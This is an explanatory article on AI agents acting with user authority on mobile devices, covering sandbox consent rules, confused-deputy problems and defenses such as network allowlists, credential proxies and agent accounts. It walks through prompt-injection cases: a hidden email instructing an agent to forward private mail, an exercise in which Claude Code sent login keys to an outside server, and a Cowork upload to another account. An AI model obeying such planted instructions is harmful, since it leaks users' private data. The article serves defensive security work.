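# AI agents acting with user authority and the limits of the mobile app sandbox

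## How mobile sandboxes divide trust, and what an agent changes

A mobile app sandbox enforces limits on which files, processes, devices and network addresses an app can reach. Android and iOS put every third-party app inside one. The sandbox keeps apps away from each other's data and leaves many everyday decisions, such as which photo to send to which friend, to the user.

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal a user has set. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading mail, running a command or sending a message. On a phone, an agent reads, chooses and acts in the user's place. It works with user authority, meaning everything the user's accounts, logins and device permissions allow the user to do. Such agents are already products. Google's 2026 post *Android’s Agentic Future* describes how its assistant Gemini operates apps on Android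 phones when the user tells it to. Such an agent can do serious harm without crossing any boundary the sandbox enforces.

### Each app is its own principal

On a traditional desktop computer, every program a person starts runs under that person's account, so it can open whatever the person can. Android instead gives each app its own Unix user ID and runs it in its own process, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* page. Older systems gave these IDs to human account holders. The kernel, the core of the operating system, separates two apps much as it would separate two people sharing one machine. If an app tries to read another app's data, or to dial the phone without permission, the attempt fails because the app's user ID doesn't have the right to do so. To break out of the sandbox on a properly configured phone, an attacker generally has to compromise the Linux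 kernel.

An app has to go through the platform for anything outside its own directory. Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019) give location as an example in *The Android Platform Security Model*. The app sends a request to the location service, which checks whether the user ID behind the request holds the location permission. Google also added a filter in Android 8 that limits which kernel functions an app may call. Since Android 9, newer apps have each run under a separate system policy that the app cannot loosen.

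Each Android app is a security principal, a party to whom a system assigns rights and attributes actions. Mayrhofer and colleagues, most of them Google engineers, list this among the platform's five rules and conclude from it that an app is not a fully authorised agent for the user's actions. They reason from the desktop, where ransomware can encrypt all of a person's files without breaking any rule, because the account it runs under may rewrite them. The attacker needs no exploit if the victim starts the program. Google (2019) introduced this point about apps with the words "most importantly" when it announced the paper.

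iOS separates apps in a similar way. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each third-party app has its own home directory and can reach other information only through services that the system explicitly provides. Apple controls access to user information and to features such as iCloud through entitlements, which developers declare and which are digitally signed so that nobody can change them afterwards.

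### Three parties, each with a veto

The rule that matters most here is multi-party consent. In Android's standard case three parties have a say over an action: the user, the app's developer and the platform. Any of them can veto it. In short form:

> allowed only if user AND developer AND platform agree

The default is to block an action if any party does not agree. Mayrhofer and colleagues use "consent" to mean any method by which a party declares or enforces its intent, as distinct from consent in privacy law. The developer also represents content producers and service providers. On an employer-managed phone, the employer can become another party through its policy.

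Users control data in shared storage, apps control their private directories and memory, and the platform controls special locations such as the list of granted permissions. A party that controls a piece of data still needs the other parties involved to agree before it can act on that data.

The paper works through the ordinary share dialog. Suppose a photo goes from a gallery app to a messaging app.

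- The user consents by picking the messaging app in the dialog.
- The gallery's developer consents by having the app start the share, with the photo it is willing to let out.
- The messaging app's developer consents by accepting the photo.
- The platform consents by carrying the photo across, and by making sure that the messaging app can reach that photo and nothing else over the same link.

These four decisions happen at different times. Developers express theirs mainly in code, which they signed and shipped long before anyone took the photo, and the platform's is also in code. Only the user decides on the spot, about this particular photo and recipient.

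### What the model assumes about the user

The Android model trusts users to say what they want, but it does not assume they are security experts, so the system must not push difficult security decisions onto people who lack the skill to make them. The user's consent is also not enough on its own, because it is only one of the three consents the model requires.

Mayrhofer and colleagues concede that, at first glance, this leaves users with less power than a desktop system does. They defend the design by arguing that if no app can act with the user's full privileges, nobody can trick the user into letting an app take data that other apps control. Even if a victim taps "allow" on every prompt from a scam app, that app still can't read the bank app's private files, because the bank's developer never agreed to open them.

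Consent only counts if it comes from the right person. The lock screen is meant to ensure this, and Mayrhofer and colleagues note that the system cannot reliably enforce user consent without it. But a lock screen only establishes who unlocked the phone. It cannot tell whether a later tap came from a finger or from software. The Android model lists injecting input into other apps and reading their screens among the threats it must address.

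### How an agent works

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe the agent loop step by step in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They studied OpenClaw and similar open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and support third-party add-ons. The same loop describes an agent on a phone. For example, a user might ask a phone agent to find a hotel booking in their email and text the address to a friend.

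The agent runtime is ordinary software around the model that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces any limits. The runtime begins by collecting its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant memory and the user's request. These form the context, which is all the text and images the model receives at one step. If the model outputs a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the context and passes the longer context back to the model.

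For the hotel task, the model might first produce a call to search the mailbox for "hotel". The runtime runs the search and appends the results. The model's next call might open the booking confirmation, and the one after that might send a text message with the address. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

The model only produces requests, and the runtime carries them out with its own rights. On a phone, those rights can be broad. *ActReal* (2026) describes agents that come preinstalled or run as privileged system components, and these can use permissions that Android reserves for software signed with the platform's own key. According to the paper, such permissions allow an agent to capture the screen, launch other apps and inject input. Such an agent can move between apps without breaking out of a sandbox because the platform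 has granted it access.

The context is the weak point. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four feed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. The agents' instruction files usually contain security guidance, which could easily include a line such as "never forward private mail". But that line would only be advice to the model, because no separate program enforces it and text that arrives later in the context can override it.

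### Prompt injection

The mailbox might also contain a second email, sent by a stranger. It mentions a hotel, so the search returns it along with the real booking. In the body, the stranger asks any assistant that handles this mailbox to forward the user's recent private messages to an outside address. The stranger can hide this request from people, for example by using white text on a white background. The runtime appends the whole email to the context, as it would any other search result.

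If the model follows that sentence as though the user had written it, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without direct access to the AI system plants text where the system will later read it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the problem is hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never reads the input as a command. Developers can't build the same guarantee into a language model, because it predicts the next token, roughly the next fragment of a word, from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training a model to favour the user's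 instructions and marking outside text as data both make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

How often an agent follows planted instructions varies with the model and the test. *LivePI* (2026) includes an attack almost identical to the one above, in which planted text tells the agent to read recent private messages and forward a summary to an unauthorised recipient. Across its 50 email cases, which also cover other malicious goals, attacks succeeded between 2 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the model. Planted text in group chats worked against every model tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent depending on the model.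 Unlike a stranger sending an email, these attackers could see the whole conversation.

Some later results are better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's model Opus 5, working as a browser agent, resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. A single planted email is therefore unlikely to succeed against such a model, but an attacker can send the same email to a million people at almost no cost. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has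 already found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler recorded statistics on its own use in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one day a user named the billing file for that output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

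The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the user took advantage of that right by naming the file as the destination for debugging output. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate rights that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it. The licence was meant for writing statistics and the user's rights for writing debugging output, but the compiler had no way to tell the operating system which to apply.

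Hardy finds that none of the obvious fixes works. The compiler cannot reject all file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot reject only the billing file's name, because the directory contains other sensitive files and more will be added. Tymshare added a system call that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable grant of one specific right. A capability both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already holding one.

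The problem at Tymshare depended on what Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone allowed through. Nobody there has to show which right they are using or whom they are acting for.

A phone agent that is logged in to its user's mail and messages is in much the same position. It can forward any message at any time, and the call need not record who wanted it. David C makes the same comparison. Engineers can repair a classic confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do when it goes wrong. Hardy's story suggests a reason for the difference, though this is an inference. The Tymshare compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging, so the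 purpose of each write was clear inside the program, but the compiler had no way to state it. A model generates a call to forward mail from its whole context, and nothing in the call reliably shows whether the user's sentence or the stranger's produced it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly, as one in which the agent uses its own greater permissions for a user who lacks them. If R is the set of permitted pairs, then (user, target) is not in R but (agent, target) is. An example is an employee who may not see the salary database but gets an agent with administrator rights to show it. The hotel case does not meet this definition, because the user is entitled to read and forward their own mail. A runtime that only made sure the agent never exceeded its user's rights would therefore let the agent forward the mail.

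### The planted email against the rules

If the agent obeys the planted sentence, the model produces a call to forward the private messages, and the runtime carries it out in the mail app. The Android rules apply to this action.

The mail app's storage stays private because the agent has used the app's own screens, as the user would, and has not opened its files. The process boundary also holds, since nobody has put code into another app or exploited the kernel. The stranger has not run any code on the phone.

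The permissions are in order. The mail app may use the network, and the user had to let the agent operate the mail app so that it could find the booking. The mail app's developer built a forward button and offers it to whoever is logged in. The platform has checked that an authorised agent is working in an approved app, and the user started the task.

Researchers treat this kind of attacker as a normal case. *MobileProbe* (2026) assumes an unprivileged app developer or content publisher who has no root access, cannot see the agent's internals and cannot alter the user's prompt. Such an attacker only needs to supply text that the agent will read.

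Android's threat model covers hostile content, mostly files that exploit bugs in the code that processes them, such as media libraries. One defense is to isolate that code and reduce its privileges. A media codec, for instance, cannot fetch underlying resources by itself if the user has not granted access. In the hotel agent, by contrast, the component that reads a stranger's email can also send the user's mail.

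Google describes controls for Gemini that go beyond the classic sandbox. Gemini can work only in apps the user has allowed, and it is designed to ask for confirmation before making a purchase. Neither control would stop the agent from forwarding the message, because the task requires the mail app and forwarding is not a purchase. Google also names prompt injection as a threat and is building new safeguards against it into Android. These may well help, and the need for them is consistent with the point that the existing rules do not cover this case.

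### The check that goes missing

The consent rule shows what has changed. For an action *a*, write U(*a*), D(*a*) and P(*a*) for the agreement of the user, the developer and the platform:

> allowed(*a*) only if U(*a*) AND D(*a*) AND P(*a*)

When an app forwards an email, D and P are true for almost any email and recipient. The developer and the platform settled their answers in advance and left the choice of message and recipient to the user, so the difference between a good forward and a disastrous one depended on U.

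When an agent acts, its output replaces the user's own answer, U(*a*). That output depends on the context *c*, so the term becomes G(*a*, *c*). In the hotel example, *c* contains a sentence that the stranger wrote, which gives an outsider some influence over a term that was supposed to be independent of outsiders. This removes one of the three independent checks, and the other two cannot make up for it because their designers meant them to defer to the user on this question. This is an inference from Android's published rules. Mayrhofer and colleagues do not draw it in the December 2020 edition of their paper, which describes Android 11.

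The loss has limits. D and P still apply wherever they never depended on the user's choice, so an agent that follows a planted instruction still cannot read the bank app's private files from storage. The user's own check was never perfect either, as decades of successful phishing show. The user also agreed to the task, though nobody asked them about the forward. But every action a person can take with a few taps in apps where they are already logged in remains exposed, and for most people that includes their mail, money and private conversations.

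Proposed remedies differ in where they add protection. Pirch and colleagues would treat the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as a kernel, so that the isolation and privilege separation of ordinary operating systems apply to agents too. Others would make the agent a separate principal instead of having it act under its user's identity, and give it limited rights that the user can narrow or withdraw. A third approach, information flow control, would label data by source and secrecy and have the runtime check the labels before any data reaches a tool or a recipient. A fourth would have agents use declared actions, which are operations that an app's developer has published for agents to call, instead of reading the screen and tapping wherever a person could.

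## The view that operating-system isolation carries over

AI agents read files, start programs and open network connections, and operating systems have restricted these actions for decades. Pirch and colleagues therefore regard agent security as largely a known problem and argue that established techniques would fix many of the weaknesses in current agents. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from running three agent products. Its *How we contain Claude across products* recommends building the boundary around an agent first, using mature isolation tools.

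Both assume that an attacker will sometimes control what the model outputs. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted and don't expect models to become resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future. They want an agent runtime to stay secure when its model follows planted text, just as an operating system should stay secure when a user falls for a phishing email. Anthropic describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent cloud login keys to an outside server. Because the employee had entered the prompt, the defenses built into the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented the leak.

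Such limits add a term to the consent rule, in which the agent's output G(*a*, *c*) has taken the place of the user's own answer. The new term is the sandbox's check S(*a*), which depends on the action alone and not on the context:

> allowed(*a*) only if G(*a*, *c*) AND D(*a*) AND P(*a*) AND S(*a*)

Planted text can change G but not S. However, S gives the same result whether the action began with the user's request or with a stranger's email. A sandbox can block a harmful action only if it differs from useful actions in something the sandbox checks, such as the file or server involved.

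### Agents described as operating systems

Pirch and colleagues match each part of an agent to a part of an operating system:

| Part of an agent | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Language model | Untrusted user |
| Agent runtime | Kernel |
| Tools | System calls |
| Skills | Programs |
| Context | Memory |
| Files | Storage |
| Gateway | Network |
| Timed tasks | Scheduler |

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file. A skill is an add-on, often from a third party, that describes how to do a task and may include its own tools. The gateway receives messages and checks who may talk to the agent.

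An engineer can use this table to check an agent for each protection that an ordinary operating system provides. Many agents of the OpenClaw type have few of these protections. The model's loop, the tools, the memory and the file access all run in one zone of trust. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a runtime in which every stage has the same rights on the computer, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one stage.

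They also collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw and describe the weaknesses as ordinary software faults in a system with unusual power. Existing tools need considerable adaptation to find these faults. Two standard code scanners flagged only 21.7 and 13.8 percent of the 217 advisories that the researchers had held back for testing. Rules written for agent code raised those figures to 66.8 and 75.1 percent, but they also produced many false alarms on live code.

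The table treats the model as a user, whereas a mobile system would treat the agent as an app. Treating the agent as a user, as on a desktop computer, would keep it out of other people's data but would not limit what it did with its owner's mail. Pirch and colleagues also borrow from the app model. They suggest that each skill declare the permissions it needs, as apps do on Android and iOS, so that a weather skill could not read private email.

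OpenAI considered using AppContainer, an app-style sandbox in Windows, for its coding agent Codex, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. AppContainer suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance. OpenAI rejected it as too narrow because Codex runs shells, package managers and whatever other programs the model chooses. Anyone writing a fixed permission list for a general phone assistant would face the same difficulty.

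### Limited file views and system-call filters

A sandbox for an agent usually restricts file access first. When the model issues a command, the runtime runs it in a process with reduced rights, and the operating system applies the same limits to every process the command starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere but write only inside the workspace, which normally means the project folder and some temporary folders.

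Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a similar arrangement. Sandboxed commands can write to the working folder and a temporary folder, but they can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks those files. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example of tighter rules that a user can set, under which commands may edit a project but cannot open any file ending in ".env", where developers often keep secrets.

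Both products also make certain files inside the writable folder read-only. Claude Code loads some of its settings from the project, so a command that could edit those settings might give itself more rights. On macOS, both products enforce their restrictions with Seatbelt, Apple's sandbox framework. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, which gives a process its own restricted view of the file system.

System-call filters work at a lower level. A program has to make a system call to the kernel for nearly everything it does outside its own memory, so a filter can block whole classes of action. Linux provides a filter called seccomp, which checks each call against a list before the kernel carries it out.

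Some decisions depend on details that only appear while the program runs, such as which server it is trying to reach. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a Linux sandbox for agents that handles these separately. It works in this order:

1. Before the program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel every rule whose answer is already known, such as which folders the program may read.
2. If the program later makes a call that needs a closer look, the kernel pauses it and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox.
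3. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program can't swap the address after the check.
4. If the supervisor can't check a call safely, it refuses the call.

All ten of Wang and Zheng's tests gave the result the policy required. They included attempts to read a file outside the permitted folders and to contact a server that was not on the list. These were basic checks of whether the rules worked, so they are weak evidence of how the sandbox would hold up against a determined attacker.

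### Containers and small virtual machines

Engineers can also isolate a larger part of the agent more strongly. A container gives a group of processes its own files, process list and network, but shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine runs a separate kernel, and a microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly.

The stronger forms of isolation take longer to start. Wang and Zheng report startup times of about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container, 100 for the Firecracker microVM and 6 for Sandlock. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so people notice the delay with the slower options. Sandlock relies on the host's kernel, however, and Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM when customers who might attack each other share a machine.

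Operating-system isolation restricts only what runs inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but its built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default. If a required component is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands unsandboxed, though an administrator can make it refuse to start. To cover everything, Anthropic advises running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox program.

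Anthropic chose a different wall for each of its three products:

- On the claude.ai website, code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container that lasts for one session.
- Claude Code works on the developer's own machine with the sandbox described above, because developers can usually judge a command for themselves.
- Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can see only the folders the user has shared with it.

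Anthropic first ran all of Cowork's agent inside a virtual machine. Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, so the engineers moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. Companies also complained that the virtual machine kept their security software from monitoring the agent.

Across these products, Anthropic found the standard components dependable and traced its most serious failure to a network proxy its own engineers had written. This is good evidence that existing isolation tools also work for AI agents, though it comes from a company describing its own products.

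### Network allowlists

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that limits on an agent's file and network access depend on each other. An agent that can reach any server can send out every file it can read, and one that can change any file can alter the system to get its network access back.

A network allowlist lists the servers a program may contact. Claude Code's sandbox enforces one by making commands connect through a proxy, which runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox and checks the name of each requested server against the list. The list starts empty. Codex turns network access off by default and offers a similar proxy when a user turns access on. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

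OpenAI's work on Windows shows why a limit on an agent needs a separate identity to apply to. Its first Windows sandbox used settings that directed programs' traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore them. The Windows firewall could enforce a block, but it could not single out the agent's commands while they ran under the user's own account. Wiesen and OpenAI therefore created two extra Windows accounts for the agent's commands, and the firewall blocks network access for one of them. Other researchers would take the use of separate accounts for agents much further.

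An allowlist still lets an agent use anything the approved servers offer. Cowork's list had to include the address of Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude. An outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to that address, where they landed in a different customer's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as granting a capability, because it permits everything that anyone can do through that server.

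Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the login token issued to that virtual machine. Sandlock offers a more general version, with rules that can specify the type of web request and the path on the server as well as the server's name. A program could then be allowed to read from a service but not post to it. For encrypted traffic, the program must trust a special certificate so that the proxy can read the request.

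### Proxies that hold credentials

An agent often needs to log in to a service, but the programs it runs don't need to hold the password or token. A credential proxy keeps the secret outside the sandbox. In Claude Code the optional version works like this:

1. The runtime gives the sandboxed program a placeholder in place of the real token.
2. The program sends a request containing the placeholder.
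3. The proxy checks that the request is going to a server approved for that token.
4. The proxy swaps in the real token and forwards the request.

A program that prints its login details, or sends them to the wrong server, exposes only the placeholder. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the same design, which it calls a "credential broker". Codex's cloud version instead makes secrets available while it sets up the project and deletes them before the agent starts work.

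The proxy protects the secret, but the agent can still do whatever the secret allows unless a further check limits it. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, its proxy for Git, the version-control system, attaches the real login only if the agent is sending changes to the branch set up for the task. This comes close to Hardy's capability, because the agent can use only one specific right. It works well here because "this branch only" is a simple rule that someone can write down before the agent starts.

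### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested how much of this protection actual agents have. They chose the project with the most stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from each of four categories:

- OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent with a wide range of features.
- IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation that runs many of its tools in small sandboxes.
- Nanobot is a deliberately small agent, with a core of fewer than 6,000 lines of code.
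- NemoClaw is Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container.

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean copy before every attack. They used eBPF, a Linux feature for monitoring events inside the kernel, to record what happened to files and connections without relying on the agent's own reports. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. All four agents used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, mostly with default or recommended settings. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default.

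Of the 16 attacks, 11 came from a person who could message the agent and 5 came through a malicious skill. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

| Boundary under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
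| Sandbox around the host | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network and message filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

All sixteen attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, even though its developers had published a threat model and some basic security rules. Seven succeeded against IronClaw, but four did not apply to it, partly because it has fewer features. Counting only the attacks that applied, Nanobot did slightly better than IronClaw.

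The sandbox row best supports the operating-system view. The five attacks in this row tried to change the agent's own code or settings, or to read secrets on the host computer. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none of them. Nanobot, with its sandbox on, stopped all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each stopped four. A minor mistake left IronClaw's settings open to change, and another exposed NemoClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions its model receives.

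NemoClaw also shows the limits of putting a wrapper around an agent. It protected the host well but failed all five tests of isolation between users and skills, because the wrapper encloses the whole agent and puts all its users inside the same boundary.

The choice of model matters more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models and concluded that the choice made a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That fits IronClaw, where GPT-5.5 reduced the successes only from seven to six. But on OpenClaw the successes dropped from 16 to 5. The failures included all five attacks that exploited the missing sandbox, because the model did not carry them out. The researchers did not adapt the OpenClaw attacks to the new models, though a real attacker would. A better model helped in these trials, but it is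 not guaranteed to stop reworded attacks.

### One missing wall and one granted right

With the original model, two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user obtained a secret that another user had given the agent. In the other, the agent sent a message to someone who had not contacted it. Pirch and colleagues present both as problems that operating-system methods could help with, but the two failures have different causes.

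Time-sharing computers had to prevent leaks between users long before AI agents did, and they solved the problem by giving each customer separate files and each program separate memory. An agent runtime could likewise keep a separate history and workspace for each person, and OpenAI recommends separate environments for users who must not share data. If one user's session has no access to another's files, no prompt can make the agent reveal them. The check is easy for a computer because it depends only on whose data it is.

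The unwanted message is harder to classify. The agent had a messaging account and could send from it, so the messaging service received a valid request from a valid login. Pirch and colleagues note that the developers had built these agents to reply to people who write to them, so a standard allowlist rule that permitted only replies would have stopped this attack. But many people want an agent that can also start conversations, and a rule that permits those must allow some unexpected messages. Even a strict list of contacts doesn't show whether the user wanted this particular message to go to someone on the list.

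Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), who propose an operating system for agents in *AgentKernel*, acknowledge that a prompt injection inside a tool's result is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule. They compare this to a network filter that inspects packets but misses SQL injection. They would keep the kernel's checks and add a layer above them that tracks where content came from and what the agent may do with it.

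Wang and Zheng find a similar limit at the operating-system level. An agent becomes dangerous when it has private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in the same context. Confining one process can't separate the three, because a legitimate step often needs them all. They propose splitting the task into stages, each with its own sandbox, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access. The kernel can enforce the split, but an attacker who influences one stage can still shape the data it passes to the next. They leave that problem to methods that track data by its origin.

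### The hotel booking inside a sandbox

All of these protections apply to the hotel task. The phone agent might connect to the mail and messaging services directly, run any code in a well-built sandbox and then read the stranger's email.

- If the email asks for the user's photos, the agent can't open them, because the sandbox shows it only the files for this task.
- If it asks the agent to upload data to the stranger's server, the network proxy refuses the connection.
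- If it asks for the mail password, the sandboxed code has only a placeholder to give away.
- If it asks the agent to change its own settings so that the instructions survive for later tasks, the attempt fails because the settings are read-only.

These are real gains, and they hold even if the model follows every instruction in the email. But they don't stop the agent from forwarding the user's private messages by email, as the stranger in the example asked. The mail server is on the allowlist because the agent needs it to find the booking, and the proxy attaches the real login because the request is going to an approved server.

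A narrower rule could stop this attack. The task involves searching the mailbox and sending one text message, so a proxy that understood mail requests could allow searches and block outgoing email. The stranger might then ask the agent to text the private messages to an unknown number, but a rule that allowed texts only to the friend would block that too. Operating-system tools can enforce rules this specific, but somebody has to write them for each task, preferably before the agent reads any mail. This is easy for the hotel booking. But if the user asks the agent to answer everyone who wrote about a party, the list of permitted recipients has to come from the emails, so the stranger could get on the list by sending an email about the party.

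The protection is weaker still for an agent that works by tapping on the screen. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude controls a computer's screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, outside the sandbox, and the user approves access app by app. On a phone, a screen-driving agent would press "forward" in the mail app, and the mail app would send the message with its own login and network permission, so a network or credential proxy around the agent would never handle the message.

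## The view that an agent needs its own identity and limited authority

When a mail service gets a "forward" request from a logged-in phone, it usually can't tell whether a person or an agent pressed the button. Several researchers and companies want to change that. They argue that an agent is a separate principal that acts for the user, distinct from both the user and the app, and should therefore have its own name, a short list of rights and a log of what it did.

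### The agent as another user of the device

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a December 2025 essay, proposes treating each agent as an additional user of the machine. An agent on a personal computer generally inherits all its owner's rights, and people rarely share all of those even with humans they trust. The essay compares this with an office, where no employee gets unrestricted access and the employer keeps logs.

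The proposal relies on mechanisms that Unix and Linux already have. The owner would create an account for the agent and set four kinds of limit:

- **Files:** The agent works in its own home directory, and the owner opens other files to it only when a task requires them.
- **Commands:** The agent can run a short list of commands and never gets administrator rights.
- **Network:** All traffic goes through a proxy that permits listed destinations and can log what passes.
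- **Resources:** The system caps the agent's use of the processor, memory, disk and bandwidth.

Most of these limits also appear in operating-system sandboxes, but the separate account makes the agent a different user from the owner. Operating systems already keep one user out of another's private files, so they keep the agent out of the owner's private photos. The agent's processes also carry its own user ID, which helps an investigator tell its actions from the owner's.

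Giving an agent its own identity is similar to what Android did when it gave each app a user ID. But a separate ID gives no protection if the rights attached to it are too broad. For example, a preinstalled phone agent can have its own ID and still have permission to capture the screen and inject taps.

### Agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft has built parts of this idea into Windows 11. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) introduced agent accounts for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in apps. The apps it operates run under a separate standard account. Users share files with that account as they would with a family member or coworker and can withdraw access at any time.

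The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the preview was off by default in December 2025, and an administrator who turned it on did so for everyone on the PC. An agent could ask for read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user could choose to always allow access, never allow it or be asked every time.

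That choice covered all six folders together, so an agent that needed one receipt from Downloads could also change the family photos. Microsoft's principles on the same page are stricter, requiring an agent's rights to be "granular, specific and time bound" and never to exceed those of the user who started it.

In November 2025, Microsoft added an Agent ID, separate from the user's ID, for auditing each action (*Ignite 2025*, 2025). It then offered other developers a similar separation through Microsoft Execution Containers, where the developer states an agent's limits and Windows enforces them (*Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026). In one mode, the agent gets its own session and account. Its identity can be local or come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, and Windows attributes everything in the container to that identity. The separate session also stops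 the agent from injecting input into the user's desktop. Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first, which excludes agents that need a desktop to click through apps.

Execution Containers became generally available in October 2026, but some of the identity features were still missing. Microsoft promised that Entra would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that policies for managing the containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, were not yet available either.

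Coding agents get weaker separation. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, they run in the user's own session, where Windows can tag their processes and put their tool calls in containers. A tag helps a company find out which program deleted a file, but it doesn't prevent the deletion.

Companies clearly want to keep track of their agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in its management service, Agent 365, in about six months. But Microsoft also lists "who owns each agent" among the questions this scale raises, so registering an agent evidently doesn't settle who is responsible for it, let alone what it may do.

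### Passwords, sessions and tokens

A local account can't limit what happens in a mailbox on a remote server. To find the hotel booking, the agent needs access to the mail service. The user could give it a password, a logged-in session, or a token.

An agent that has the user's password for a service can do nearly everything the user can do there, often including changing the password itself. The service attributes the agent's actions to the user, and the user can withdraw the agent's access only by changing the password. Sharing a logged-in session has much the same effect until the session expires or the user ends it.

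OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, lets the user hand over less:

1. The agent's software sends the user to the mail service's sign-in page with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named bundle of rights, such as "read mail".
2. The user signs in there and approves the scopes, so the agent never sees the password.
3. The service issues an access token tied to those scopes, usually with an expiry time.
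4. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the service refuses anything outside the scopes.

If the agent holds only a token for reading mail, the service will refuse to forward any mail, even if the planted email has fooled the model. This restriction doesn't help if the agent taps through the mail app instead.

A token can also record who is acting for whom. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for this in 2020 called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the service can't tell the agent from the user, from delegation, in which the token names both. In simplified form, a delegated token might contain:

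```
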